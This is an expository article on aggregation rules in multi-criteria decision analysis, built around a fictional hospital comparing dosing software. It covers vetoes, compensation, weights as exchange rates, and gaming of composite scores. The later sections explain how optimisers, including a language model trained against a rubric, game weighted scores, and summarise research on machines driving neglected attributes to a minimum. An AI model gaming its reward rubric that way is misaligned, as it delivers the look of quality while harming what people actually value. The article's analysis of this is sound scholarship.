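# Combining vetoes, preferences and uncertainty when judging against several criteria

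## What has to be combined in a verdict on several criteria

Multi-criteria decision analysis is the study of how to judge, rank or choose between things that differ in more than one respect that matters. A bank reading loan applications has this problem, and so does a city comparing tram routes or a hospital buying equipment. Each has a set of candidates (the things to judge) and several criteria (the respects in which to judge them, each with its own scale). An aggregation rule is a procedure for combining the separate judgements into an overall verdict or ranking. The most familiar one is the weighted sum, which multiplies a candidate's score on each criterion by a weight and adds the products to give a composite score.

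The separate judgements differ in kind. Some failures should rule a candidate out, some qualities are merely desirable, and sometimes the assessor (the person, instrument or model doing the judging) has too little evidence to say either way. A weighted sum needs a number for each of these, and the numbers don't show which kind of judgement they represent.

### Four releases of dosing software

Suppose a hospital is choosing between four releases, P, Q, R and S, of software that works out drug doses for individual patients. Its reviewers score each release from 0 to 100 on safety, accuracy, clarity and affordability, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. They also set a floor, or fixed minimum, of 50 on safety. The tests of R's safety are incomplete and place its score between 45 and 71, so the reviewers enter the midpoint, 58. The figures are fictitious.

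| Release | Safety (0.4) | Accuracy (0.3) | Clarity (0.2) | Affordability (0.1) | Weighted sum | Safety floor of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 69 | fails |
| Q | 70 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 67 | passes |
| R | 58 (45 to 71) | 80 | 85 | 70 | 71.2 (66 to 76.4) | not yet clear |
| S | 90 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 69 | passes |

The sum for P is 0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 95 + 0.2 × 95 + 0.1 × 95 = 12 + 28.5 + 19 + 9.5 = 69, and the others work the same way.

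R comes first with 71.2, but it may be unsafe. If its safety turns out to be 45, its sum drops to 66 and it falls to last place. P and S tie for second at 69, although P misses the floor by 20 points and S is the safest of the four. P even beats Q, which meets the hospital's only hard requirement. The sums alone don't show whether a release meets the floor or how much of its score rests on testing rather than guesswork.

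Real assessments look much like this but are bigger. In *Software Tools for Model-Informed Precision Dosing*, Kantasiripitak, Van Daele and colleagues (2020) compared ten dosing tools. They had 22 experts rate the importance of 103 criteria, used the average ratings as weights, and added up each tool's weighted scores to rank the tools. But they warned that the overall scores "may not be the best guide" to picking a tool for a particular clinic. For example, a tool earned more points for covering more drugs, though a given clinic might care about only one or two of them.

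### Vetoes, soft preferences and uncertainty

Since the three kinds of judgement look alike as numbers, the way to tell them apart is to ask what would change each one.

A veto is a judgement on one criterion that blocks a favourable verdict whatever the results on the others. P would fail even if it were free and perfectly accurate, unless its safety score reached at least 50. Of the ten real tools, only two had a built-in module for infliximab, an antibody drug, so a clinic that needs such a module can rule out the other eight without looking at their totals. Only one tool had a module for adalimumab, another antibody drug, and it was not one of the two tools with the European CE mark for medical devices. A clinic that required both an adalimumab module and the CE mark therefore had no tool to choose from in 2020, however well the tools scored overall.

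A soft preference is a criterion on which more is better and on which a large enough gain elsewhere makes up for a loss. Clarity and affordability are like this for the hospital. At its weights, 10 points of clarity are worth 2 points of the total, and so are 20 points of affordability, so it would accept a release that was 10 points less clear if it was more than 20 points more affordable. (Whether anyone has good grounds for that exchange rate is a question about weights, and a large one.)

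Evidence can reduce uncertainty. Another round of testing might show whether R's safety is 47 or 65, but cutting its price or tidying its screens would not. The test changes what the hospital knows about R and need not change R itself, which is why filling the gap with a middling score is a mistake of its own. The survey behind the ten-tool comparison avoided this by giving experts a separate option when they did not know enough to rate a criterion's importance. Without that option, some might have put down a 5, which is also what a well-informed expert writes for a criterion of middling importance. The scoring of the tools was less protected. For some criteria, such as the link to a hospital's electronic records, the researchers could not run a test and relied on websites, published literature and the vendors' answers. In the total, a point based on a vendor's answer counts as much as a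 point based on a test.

Averaging does not remove the problem, even when the probabilities are available. Roy and Bouyssou, in *Decision-aid*, describe two services with uncertain waiting times. One averages about 30 units and hardly varies. The other averages 25 but can take anywhere from 5 to 60. A person may reasonably prefer the first, but a table that lists only the averages puts the second ahead.

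A single criterion can involve a veto, a preference and uncertainty, as safety does here. A safety score below 50 rules an option out. Above 50, safety is a soft preference with a weight of 0.4, since the hospital counts S's 90 as better than Q's 70 but would give up some of the difference for enough accuracy. R's safety score is also uncertain. Sorting the criteria into "hard" and "soft" at the start is therefore not enough. In *Questions guiding the choice of a multicriteria decision aiding method*, Roy and Slowinski (2013) likewise put two separate questions to anyone choosing a method: how to take imprecise or uncertain scores into account, and whether good scores may make up for bad ones.

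Some cases are harder to place. Suppose a fifth release arrives without its validation report, the document that describes how the vendor tested the software on patient data. Is the gap a failure, a demerit or an unknown? It could be any of them, depending on why the hospital wanted the report:

- If the hospital's rules forbid the use of any software without a report on file, the gap is a veto. Everybody knows for certain that the report is missing, so there is nothing to find out, and excellent results from the hospital's own tests would not help. Only the report would.
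- If the hospital wanted the report because staff find well-documented software easier to work with, the gap is a demerit. The reviewers might take 10 points off clarity, which costs 2 points in the sum, and a lower price could win them back.
- If the report was supposed to show how safe the software is, the gap leaves the safety score unknown. Here the hospital's own tests would do just as well, and once it had the results it could stop asking for the report.

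Asking what would change the judgement helps classify the case only after someone has said what the report was for. There can also be two answers. If the report is both compulsory under the rules and the only evidence on safety, the release fails today because the report is missing, and safety still has to be assessed when it arrives. The hospital should not enter a zero for safety, because that would mean the software is dangerous, which nobody has established.

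### Dominance, compensation and the pairs that stay unranked

Dominance can be checked without weighting the criteria. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. (Roy and Bouyssou require only the first condition, so in their usage two identical candidates dominate each other.) Dominance is appealing because it doesn't depend on people's priorities. Someone who cares mostly about safety and someone who cares mostly about price will both accept it, provided they agree on which direction is better on each scale.

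Dominance settles very little here, because no release in the hospital's table certainly dominates another. The only release that could dominate another is R, which is ahead of Q on accuracy, clarity and affordability. R dominates Q if and only if its safety is 70 or 71, at the top of its range. In every other pair, each release is better on at least one criterion, so comparing them requires a further rule for weighing gains against losses.

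The weighted sum does this by letting good results on some criteria compensate for a bad result on another. Roy and Slowinski give a precise test for whether a method allows such compensation. It compares a candidate with a copy that is significantly worse on one criterion and identical on the rest. The method allows compensation if improving the copy on the other criteria can bring it level with the original. For example, Q scores 70, 70, 60 and 60, with a sum of 67. Cutting the copy's safety to 30 lowers its sum by 16 points to 51. Raising its accuracy to 95, its clarity to 95 and its affordability to 75 then adds 7.5, 7 and 1.5 points, which brings it back to 67. P is this same copy with 20 more points of affordability, and it outranks Q only because of those points.

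Roy and Slowinski considered twelve decisions, most of them real cases that one of the two had studied. They thought a series of good results could conceivably offset a very bad one in only three: siting a nuclear power plant, designing a rural water supply and designing a chemical reactor. In the other nine, they expected the decision maker to be reluctant to accept such offsetting. These are two specialists' judgements about their own casebook, not survey results, and it is a little surprising that the nuclear plant is among the three. Still, they are evidence against treating full compensation as the default.

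Without agreed trade-offs, two candidates remain unranked if neither dominates the other. S scores 20 points higher than Q on safety, while Q scores 10 points higher on each of the other three criteria. If the hospital has said only that more is better on every criterion, Q and S are incomparable, and perfect measurements would not change that. Incomparability differs from a tie, such as the 69 that P and S share, because a tie means that two candidates are equally good. It also depends on what the hospital has said so far. Once the hospital adopts the weights, S leads Q by 69 to 67.

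R has a different problem with the floor. The hospital's preference is clear, since it rejects anything below 50, but there isn't enough evidence to tell whether R meets that floor, so R's verdict is undecided. More testing can settle this, but no amount of testing will rank Q against S. For that, the hospital needs to work out how much accuracy it would give up for safety, and ordering another study would waste its money. A pair can have both problems. Until the tests are complete, nobody knows whether R dominates Q, and if R's safety turns out to be below 70, the two are incomparable on dominance alone.

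Under either condition, people may still have to choose, whether or not they have finished judging. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls this "decisional inescapability". If the old software stops working on Friday, the hospital will have to install something. Choosing S over Q for that reason is sensible, but the hospital should not record the choice as a finding that S is better.

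### Accepting, ranking and rewarding

The right way to combine the judgements also depends on what the verdict is for. Accepting or rejecting compares each candidate with a standard, while ranking compares candidates with each other. Roy and Bouyssou liken the first to an ordinary examination and the second to a competitive one. Everybody or nobody may pass an ordinary examination, but a competitive one produces a first place even if every script is poor. Similarly, a ranking of dosing software puts one release first even if none is fit to use. A hospital choosing a single release to buy has the same problem if it simply takes the top of the list.

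There can also be a third verdict besides acceptance and rejection. Roy and Bouyssou give "accepted, rejected, sent back for more information" as an example of a set of categories, and R plainly belongs in the last. Roy and Slowinski describe a lender that sorted its credit files this way. It rejected clearly bad files after a quick check and accepted clearly good ones. It held rather good files with gaps until it had more information, and sent rather bad ones that might be worth accepting for commercial reasons to another department. A ranking would have suited the lender badly because files kept arriving, and a ranking has to compare all the files at once.

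Rewarding attaches a payment, a grade or some other benefit to the result, which gives whoever makes the candidates a reason to change them. Unlike the other two tasks, it requires a measure of how much better one version is than another. Suppose the vendor of P raises its safety from 30 to 49 and changes nothing else. The release still fails, so nothing changes for a buyer. For a sponsor paying for improvement, the 19 points may be well worth money, and a rule that pays nothing below 50 would give the vendor no credit for getting most of the way there. But if the sponsor pays by the weighted sum, the new version scores 76.6, which is more than R can reach even on the most favourable test result, although no patient should depend on this software. The sum is therefore tolerable here for measuring progress but useless for certifying a release. Rewards also encourage gaming, which means raising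 the score without raising the quality it stands for.

### The appeal of one number

Despite these objections, the composite score is popular, mostly for practical reasons. It gives every candidate a number, so any two candidates are either ranked or tied, and no pair is left incomparable as Q and S were. It is also easy to report. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for people who build indices of national performance, lists among the advantages that one figure is easier to interpret than many separate indicators, can track progress over time and helps communication with the public. The handbook also quotes an earlier account of two schools of thought. One values a single figure because it gets the attention of the media and so of policy makers, while the other would stop at the set of separate indicators because it considers the weights arbitrary.

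The remaining attraction of a single number is that it gives an optimiser a target. An optimiser is any procedure, human or mechanical, that searches for candidates with a higher score. If each candidate has one number, the optimiser looks for the largest. Anyone can pick it out from four candidates, and operational research has many techniques for searching through millions. But most interesting changes to a candidate improve one score and worsen another, and with four separate scores and no aggregation rule, the optimiser cannot tell whether such a change is an improvement overall.

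The same handbook lists the corresponding danger, that a composite may "disguise serious failings in some dimensions" if its construction is not transparent. An earlier review of such indices, Saisana and Tarantola's (2002) *State-of-the-Art Report on Current Methodologies and Practices for Composite Indicator Development*, recommends using the composite together with the indicators that went into it. For the hospital, that means keeping the whole table next to the sums, so that anyone who looked along P's row would see the 30. The table would also need notes saying that 50 is a floor and that R's 58 is the middle of a wide range, because the scores alone don't show either.

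## What a weighted sum commits its user to

A hospital that adds up weighted scores has accepted several claims about its own preferences, whether or not anyone there would agree with them. Its rule is a simple case of the additive value model, which converts the score on each criterion into a value and adds the values. In this model, a candidate x is at least as good as a candidate y exactly when

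v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ) ≥ v₁(y₁) + … + vₙ(yₙ).

Here x₁ is x's score on the first criterion, and the function v₁ converts that score into value. In a weighted sum, each of these functions is a straight line, so one more safety point adds 0.4 to the hospital's total whether the safety score is 20 or 90. Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) explains how decision makers can find the right values by systematically questioning their own preferences.

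### Preferential independence

A weighted sum fits only preferences that satisfy preferential independence. If two candidates have the same scores on some criteria, those shared scores must not affect which candidate a person prefers.

A weighted sum assumes that preferences on one criterion don't depend on the others, an assumption that is easy to violate. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2003), in *Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM*, describe a meal by its main course and its wine. Most gourmets want red wine with beef and white with fish, so their preference between the wines depends on the dish. Adding fixed values for wines and dishes cannot reproduce this, because red would have to be worth more than white with beef and less with fish. Similarly, someone who prefers pizza to steak may still prefer pizza today and steak tomorrow to pizza on both days.

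Bouyssou and Pirlot note that many authors blame such failures on badly chosen criteria. In the dinner example, adding a criterion for how well the wine suits the dish makes the weighted sum work again. This fix is reasonable there, but it makes the condition hard to refute, since anyone can blame a failure on the list of criteria.

The hospital's safety floor breaks the condition too. Take two releases that both score 30 on safety, one with an accuracy of 95 and the other with 60. The hospital will use neither, so the difference in accuracy doesn't matter. If both scored 70 on safety, that difference would matter a great deal. An additive model can't represent both attitudes, because it gives the extra 35 points of accuracy the same value each time. The hospital can avoid the conflict by first removing every release below the floor, then adding up scores for the rest.

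When a ranking satisfies independence, a sum of values can often reproduce it. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that this is possible for any complete and consistent ranking that satisfies independence if at least three criteria matter, the scales are fine enough to match any gain with an equal loss, and (roughly) no difference on one criterion is infinitely more valuable than a difference on another.

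With coarse scales, independence does not guarantee that a weighted sum can reproduce a ranking. Suppose one criterion has grades a, b and c, another has grades d, e and f, and a person ranks the nine combinations, best first, as ad, bd, ae, af, be, cd, ce, bf, cf. This ranking satisfies independence, since a always beats b and b always beats c, whatever the other grade, and the same holds for d, e and f. In a weighted sum, a and f together must be worth more than c and d, because af beats be and be beats cd. But bd also beats ae, and ce beats bf. Adding those two comparisons and cancelling b and e makes c and d worth more than a and f, which contradicts the first result.

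Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that some set of values works, and those values may not be the 0-to-100 scores the reviewers wrote down. In Dyer and Smith's *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022), Smith asks whether independence is enough to ensure additivity. Dyer answers "Yes, but", with a reservation about value functions that analysts define separately for each criterion.

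### Weights as rates of exchange

Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, explain the weights in a sum by asking how much a candidate must gain on one criterion to make up for losing one unit on another. In a weighted sum, the answer is the ratio of the two weights, whatever the candidate's scores. With weights of 0.4 for safety and 0.2 for clarity, one safety point is therefore worth two clarity points at every level. A drop in safety from 90 to 89 or from 50 to 49 lowers the total by 0.4 points. Two points of clarity make up for either drop, although the second takes a release below the hospital's floor. Munda and Nardo give the example of an environmental index in which clean air can compensate for a loss of drinking water.

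People rarely choose weights with exchange rates in mind. Munda and Nardo quote a 2003 OECD document that recommends giving greater weight to components "considered to be more significant", and the weights in the ranking of ten dosing tools came from experts' ratings of importance. Bouyssou and Pirlot call choosing weights by importance a "common but critical mistake". They write that asking whether one criterion is more important than another "makes no sense" in an additive model.

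Unlike importance, an exchange rate depends on the units. Analysts often rescale each criterion so that the worst candidate scores 0 and the best scores 100. The table shows the effect on the four releases when the weights stay at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with R's safety at its midpoint of 58.

| Release | Sum of original scores | Sum after stretching |
|---|---|---|
| P | 69 | 60 |
| Q | 67 | 41.9 |
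| R | 71.2 | 55.8 |
| S | 69 | 40 |

After the rescaling, P, the release that fails the floor, moves into first place, and S, the safest, falls from a tie for second to last. The weights and test results are the same as before. The original safety scores covered 60 points, from 30 to 90, and the accuracy scores only 35, so stretching both ranges to 100 magnifies accuracy more. One original point of accuracy used to be worth three quarters of an original safety point and is now worth about 1.3. To keep the old rates, the hospital would have to multiply each weight by the original range of its criterion and scale the results to add up to 1, which gives about 0.5, 0.22, 0.19 and 0.09. But someone who had chosen 0.4 to express how much safety matters would see no reason to change it.

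The rates also depend on which candidates are in the table. With all four releases, stretching the scales makes one original safety point worth 1.5 clarity points. If P's vendor withdrew it and the hospital stretched the scales again, one original safety point would be worth about 2.2 clarity points.

Munda and Nardo make the same point with countries. Suppose one percentage point of protected species is worth €100 million of national income. If the index switches to income per head, the rate becomes €100 per head and the weights have to change. Expressing each country's income as a percentage of the leader's doesn't help, because the point of protected species is then worth 0.1 points on the first measure and about 0.31 on the second. (The figure of €100 per head is right only for a country of a million people, so the switch changes what the index measures as well as its units. The hospital's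 table is a cleaner demonstration, since stretching a scale leaves the order on each criterion alone.)

A weight can also be a poor guide to how much a criterion affects the results. In *Weights and importance in linear aggregation* (2011), Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo examined two university rankings from 2008. They estimated how much the variation in the final scores would shrink if each criterion were held fixed, and rescaled the results to add up to 100%. In the Times Higher Education ranking, employers' opinions had a weight of 10% but accounted for 24% of the influence, while the ratio of staff to students had a weight of 20% but accounted for 9%. In the Shanghai ranking, criteria weighted at 10% and 20% all accounted for between 15% and 19%. This influence depends on how the scores vary and correlate, so it is not an exchange rate either.

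### Weights as importance

Munda and Nardo therefore conclude that anyone who wants weights to express importance must give up the sum and use a non-compensatory rule. They favour rules in the tradition of Condorcet, the eighteenth-century voting theorist, which compare candidates in pairs. In each pair, the candidate that is better on a criterion receives that criterion's full weight, however small the lead. Stretching a criterion's scale does not change which candidate is better on it, so a weight can keep its meaning when the units change.

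Let B(x, y) be the set of criteria on which x is better than y. In *Noncompensatory Preferences*, Fishburn (1976) defines preferences as non-compensatory if, whenever B(x, y) = B(z, w) and B(y, x) = B(w, z), a person prefers x to y if and only if they prefer z to w. The preference between two options therefore depends only on which criteria favour each option, not on the size of the differences.

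The hospital's sum fails this test. P is worse than Q on safety and better on everything else, and the same is true of P against S and of Q against S. A non-compensatory rule must therefore give the same result for all three pairs, but the weighted sum puts P ahead of Q, ties P with S, and puts Q behind S.

But treating the weights as votes does not protect patients. P beats Q, R and S by 0.6 to 0.4 each time, because it wins on the three lighter criteria and its large shortfall on safety counts no more than a one-point shortfall would. Giving safety more than half the total weight would reverse those results, but safety alone would then decide every comparison, even on a one-point lead. Munda and Nardo acknowledge that their rule may lose information about the strength of preferences, and the hospital needs that information to tell a slightly less safe release from a dangerous one.

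Fishburn also proved that if non-compensatory preferences give a complete and consistent ranking, and each criterion has at least three levels that a person ranks differently, the ranking must be a priority order, which consults a lower criterion only when the higher ones are tied. Majority voting avoids this result because it isn't consistent and can produce cycles in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021), in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, argue that priority orders are unreasonable mainly when differences are tiny, because a trivial lead on the top criterion then outweighs a huge loss on the next. They find priority orders more sensible for choices such as between two phones that differ substantially in price and storage.

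The first half of Munda and Nardo's argument is a short calculation that holds for any weighted sum, but the second half applies only if the weights must express importance. A hospital can keep the sum by asking how much of one criterion it would give up for a gain in another, instead of which criterion matters most.

### Candidates that no weights can select

Even correct exchange rates leave some candidates without a chance. Caperna (2018), in *Step 6*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a monkey choosing between three foods. One scores 9 for safety and 2 for taste, another scores 1 and 10, and the last scores 5 on both. None dominates another. Caperna compares them at equal weights, where the balanced food comes last with 5.0 against 5.5 for each of the others, but it would fail to win at any weights. Let w be the weight on safety and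 1 − w the weight on taste:

- The safe food scores 9w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 7w, which is more than 5 whenever w is above 3/7, or about 0.43.
- The tasty food scores w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 9w, which is more than 5 whenever w is below 5/9, or about 0.56.

Every possible weight meets at least one of these conditions, so something always beats the balanced food.

Q has the same problem, because no choice of weights ranks it first while both P and S are in the running. Mixing 70% of S's scores with 30% of P's gives 72 for safety, 70.5 for accuracy and 63.5 for each of the other two criteria, which is better than Q on every criterion. At any weights, the same mixture of S's and P's totals therefore exceeds Q's total, so at least one of those two releases must be ahead of Q. The hospital cannot install such a mixture, but it can install Q, which meets the floor and has no score below 60. If the hospital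 first removes P for failing the floor, Q beats S whenever the weight on safety is below one third, provided the other three weights stay in proportion.

### Degrees of compensation

Other formulas make it harder for good scores to make up for bad ones. The weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. The minimum uses only a candidate's lowest score.

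| Release | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 69 | 59.9 | 30 |
| Q | 67 | 66.8 | 60 |
| S | 69 | 66.8 | 50 |

P and S were tied, but S leads P by about 7 points on the geometric mean and by 20 points on the minimum. Q, which could never win on the arithmetic mean, comes first on the minimum and leads S by 0.03 points on the geometric mean.

The geometric mean still has exchange rates, but they change with the scores. For small changes, one safety point is worth about 6.3 clarity points to P, whose safety is poor and whose clarity is excellent, but only 1.1 to S. Caperna shows the same effect with a country that scores 10 for food, 8.6 for drinking water and 1.4 for sanitation. One more point on either water or sanitation raises the arithmetic mean by about 5%. The geometric mean rises by about 4% if the point goes to water and about 20%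 if it goes to sanitation. Designers can also mix the two formulas. The European Skills Index, which Caperna cites, takes arithmetic means within each of its dimensions and a geometric mean across them, so that weakness in a whole dimension is harder to offset.

The geometric mean still does not enforce a floor. A release with 45 for safety and 100 for everything else would score 72.7, ahead of P, Q and S, and the hospital would still have to reject it. Taking logarithms turns the geometric mean's product into a sum, so it ranks candidates exactly as an additive model with curved value functions would. The objection that some candidates are out of reach therefore applies to weighted sums of raw scores, and curved value functions can sometimes answer it.

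The minimum blocks compensation on every criterion. A release with perfect scores except for 29 on affordability would rank below P, although the hospital is willing to trade affordability against other criteria. And S would keep its minimum of 50 if its safety fell from 90 to 51. The minimum also fails Fishburn's condition, since P loses to Q while Q beats S. Bouyssou's *Some remarks on the notion of compensation in MCDM* (1986) proposes four definitions similar to Fishburn's. A floor depends on how bad a score is, and Fishburn's condition excludes that information. A non-compensatory rule in his sense would therefore not suit the hospital, which needs to block only some compensation.

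### The case for explicit weights

A defender of the sum can accept most of these criticisms and reply that other methods also make trade-offs but leave them unstated. A committee that looks over the table and picks S instead of Q gives up 10 points on each of three criteria for 20 points of safety, without stating the rate of exchange. Some theorists go further and hold that any consistent pattern of choice implies a score. The minimum sets a rate too, since improvements to scores above the lowest count for nothing. The main question in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, a chapter from a later edition of Keeney and Raiffa's book (1993), is how much of one objective a person would give up for a fixed gain on another. Once the hospital writes down its answers, a pharmacist can object that two clarity points are far too few to make up for one safety point, and the committee can check whether a different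 rate would change the winner.

Bouyssou and Pirlot retell a well-known example of how to get such answers without mentioning importance. A consultant is choosing between five offices on commuting time, access to clients, services, size and monthly cost. He drops one office because another dominates it, and a second because another is better on nearly everything. He then answers questions about exchanges to compare the remaining three. He would accept five more minutes of commuting to have another 8% of his clients nearby. Moving from no services to basic ones is worth $250 a month to him, but moving from basic to full services is worth only $100. After each answer, he adjusts the offices' figures so that they are equal on one criterion, and removes that criterion from the comparison. Eventually one office dominates the last of its rivals. Scoring services as 0, 1 and 2 would have misled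 him, because the two steps are not worth the same to him.

The same questions can produce weights. For two imaginary releases that differ only in safety and clarity, the hospital can ask how much extra clarity would make up for a fall in safety from 80 to 70. If the answer is 20 points, safety has twice the weight of clarity on these scales. If the same 10 points of safety are also worth 40 of affordability, and 30 points of safety are worth 40 of accuracy, the hospital's weights follow from these three answers and the requirement that the weights add up to 1. Each answer refers to a stated range on a stated scale. Munda and Nardo accept this trade-off method as the only consistent source of weights for a sum, though they think it very complex in practice and say it cannot work when scores are uncertain. That last restriction is too strong, because the questions can be about imaginary releases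 with known scores. The hospital can therefore settle its exchange rates before it knows how safe R is. But the method is still difficult in practice. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that judgements about fictitious candidates are harder to make, and that when each question builds on earlier answers, one imprecise answer can distort many of the values that follow.

Weights from such questions resolve the complaints about arbitrary units and hidden trade-offs. If someone stretches a scale, the new weight can be calculated from the old one, without anyone deciding again how much safety matters. Good weights alone don't resolve the objections to a constant rate and to unreachable candidates. Asking about several ranges can reveal that a safety point is worth more at 60 than at 90, and the hospital can then use curved values instead of raw scores. If the answers show that preferences on some criteria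 depend on the scores on others, the hospital will have to redesign its criteria or give up the additive model.

The defence fails where the hospital is unwilling to trade. If the reviewers were asked how many points of clarity would make up for a fall in safety from 55 to 45, they should reply that no number would. That answer is useful, but it sets a floor on safety rather than a weight. An exchange rate, however carefully chosen, also cannot fill in R's missing safety results. Even the consultant rejected every location that failed to meet his requirements before he considered exchanges among the five offices.

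## Why a composite score invites gaming

The hospital has so far compared four finished releases. But a vendor who knows the weights can tailor a release to them before the reviewers see it.

### Where the effort goes

Suppose the maker of Q has 20 units of effort left before the deadline. Gaining a point of safety takes 4 units, accuracy 2, affordability 1 and clarity half a unit, since rewriting a screen is easier than tracking down rare dosing errors. Each unit of effort put into a criterion raises the sum by that criterion's weight divided by the units needed per point.

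| Criterion | Weight | Cost of a point | Gain in the sum per unit | Points for 20 units | Q's new sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.4 | 4 | 0.1 | 5 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 0.3 | 2 | 0.15 | 10 | 70 |
| Clarity | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 40 | 75 |
| Affordability | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 20 | 69 |

The vendor therefore puts all its effort into clarity. Q's clarity rises from 60 to 100, which raises its sum from 67 to 75 and puts it ahead of R, at 71.2, while Q's safety stays at 70. The same effort on safety would have added only 2 points to the sum. As long as the weights and the effort needed per point stay constant, the vendor has no reason to split its effort until the score that raises the sum most for the same effort reaches 100.

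Moderate changes to the scoring rule don't remove the incentive to put all the effort into clarity. With weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, safety counts six times as much as clarity, yet a unit of effort still raises the composite score by 0.2 if spent on clarity and only 0.15 if spent on safety. Under the geometric mean, which penalizes low scores, the highest composite score still comes from spending all 20 units on clarity.

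Whether this is gaming depends on what the weights and scores mean. If the hospital really would give up 1 point of safety for 2 points of clarity, and the screens really are better, the vendor has found the cheapest way to give the hospital something it values, which isn't cheating. It is a problem if the hospital chose 0.4 and 0.2 to express how important each criterion is rather than that trade-off, or if clarity scores are easy to raise because the reviewers' checklist gives points for large type and short sentences whether or not nurses can follow the screens.

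A loose checklist does more damage inside a composite than outside one. It makes points easier to earn, so it attracts effort, and the weighted sum then lets those points make up for losses on any other criterion. Forty points for clarity that reflect no real improvement add 8 to the total, which is enough to hide a fall in safety from 70 to 50. If the hospital judged each criterion separately, it would be misled only about clarity. The same arithmetic applies to anything that responds to a score, including a language model trained against a rubric (a written list of criteria, often weighted).

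### When one task is hard to measure

The maker of Q is at least scored on safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask how to pay people when one of their tasks is hard or impossible to measure. In their model, a principal wants work done and an agent divides effort among several tasks. The principal sees only noisy measures of the results and pays a wage that rises linearly with each measure, so the wage is itself a weighted sum.

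Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Standardised tests cover basic skills and miss things like curiosity, creative thinking and spoken communication. Call basic skills task 1 and higher-order thinking task 2. If task 2 has no measure at all, and the teacher does some work on both, the best bonus per point of test score is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

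B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the school. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how quickly work on one makes the other more burdensome. r is the teacher's aversion to risk, and σ₁² is the variance of the noise in the test.

The numerator is the value of basic skills minus the value of the thinking skills that the bonus crowds out. Suppose one more unit of either task is worth 1 to the school and C₁₂ is half of C₂₂. The numerator is then 0.5, so the bonus on a perfectly accurate test should be half what it would be if the teacher taught only basic skills. If thinking skills are valuable enough, the best bonus is zero or negative. But if teaching basic skills makes thinking skills easier to teach, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger. Noise in the test also reduces the best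 bonus, because the school has to compensate a risk-averse teacher for an unpredictable wage.

The result is most extreme if the agent is assumed to care only about total effort, so that an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another. Any bonus for the measured task then draws all effort away from the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to home remodelling, where a customer can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how courteous and attentive to detail the builder is. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best linear contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

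This conclusion holds only if the builder will do some work without a bonus and divide that work as the customer asks. That is plausible for an employee with some professional pride, but less so for a software vendor who stops work when the payments stop. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest regrouping jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest. For example, a hospital could pay one firm by results for the screens and another a fixed fee for the dosing calculations.

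The model also implies that reviewers who can't measure safety well would have to weaken the rewards for the other criteria to protect it. Reviewers who distrust their safety tests may instead want to shift weight from safety to the criteria they can measure, but that would further increase the reward for clarity relative to safety.

### When the score leaves a criterion out

A criterion left out of the score has a weight of zero, so a vendor can profit by making it worse. *Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization* (Kabra, Karzand and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2003 the healthcare company Pacificare began rewarding hospitals for performing certain procedures, and that several measures outside the scheme then deteriorated.

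In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse how bad such gaming can get. They describe the world by L attributes, all of which a person values. A machine optimises a proxy, a substitute objective that depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Both C and the person's utility U are continuous and strictly increase with every attribute, and each attribute has a lowest possible value.

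If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits must be at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could improve its objective by lowering an omitted attribute further and using the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes. This isn't necessarily a disaster, since the gains might outweigh the losses.

The paper's main theorem concerns the set of states that are feasible and give the person at least some utility u. If this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every u, then optimising any continuous, strictly increasing proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Loosely, compactness means that a large enough move in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, at least one incomplete proxy lets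 the machine keep improving its objective without leaving the person permanently below some level of utility.

One example is a system that recommends content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement, with equal weights, ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In the simulation, utility rises at first and then falls. The loss is limited because pushing the neglected attributes below zero would free no further resources.

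The hospital example shows why the condition matters. Suppose the hospital drops safety from the score, and the maker of Q can save 4 units of effort for every point of safety it gives up. Cutting safety from 70 to 40 frees 120 units, exactly enough to raise accuracy, clarity and affordability to 100. By the hospital's original weights, which include safety, the new release scores 76, up from 67, so the omission seems to have helped.

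Weighted sums and constant costs fail the compactness condition. Under them, trading safety for other scores stays equally worthwhile however little safety is left, until the other scores reach their ceiling. But a safety score of 40 is below the hospital's floor. The theorem applies to preferences under which a loss matters more as the attribute becomes scarce, and a weighted sum cannot represent those preferences. An analyst who used the sum to check whether the omission had done any harm would therefore miss the problem.

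Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell discuss two remedies. One is to make the machine hold omitted attributes constant, which is difficult if nobody has listed them. The other is to revise the proxy repeatedly, but they can guarantee improvement only if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

### Three faults with different cures

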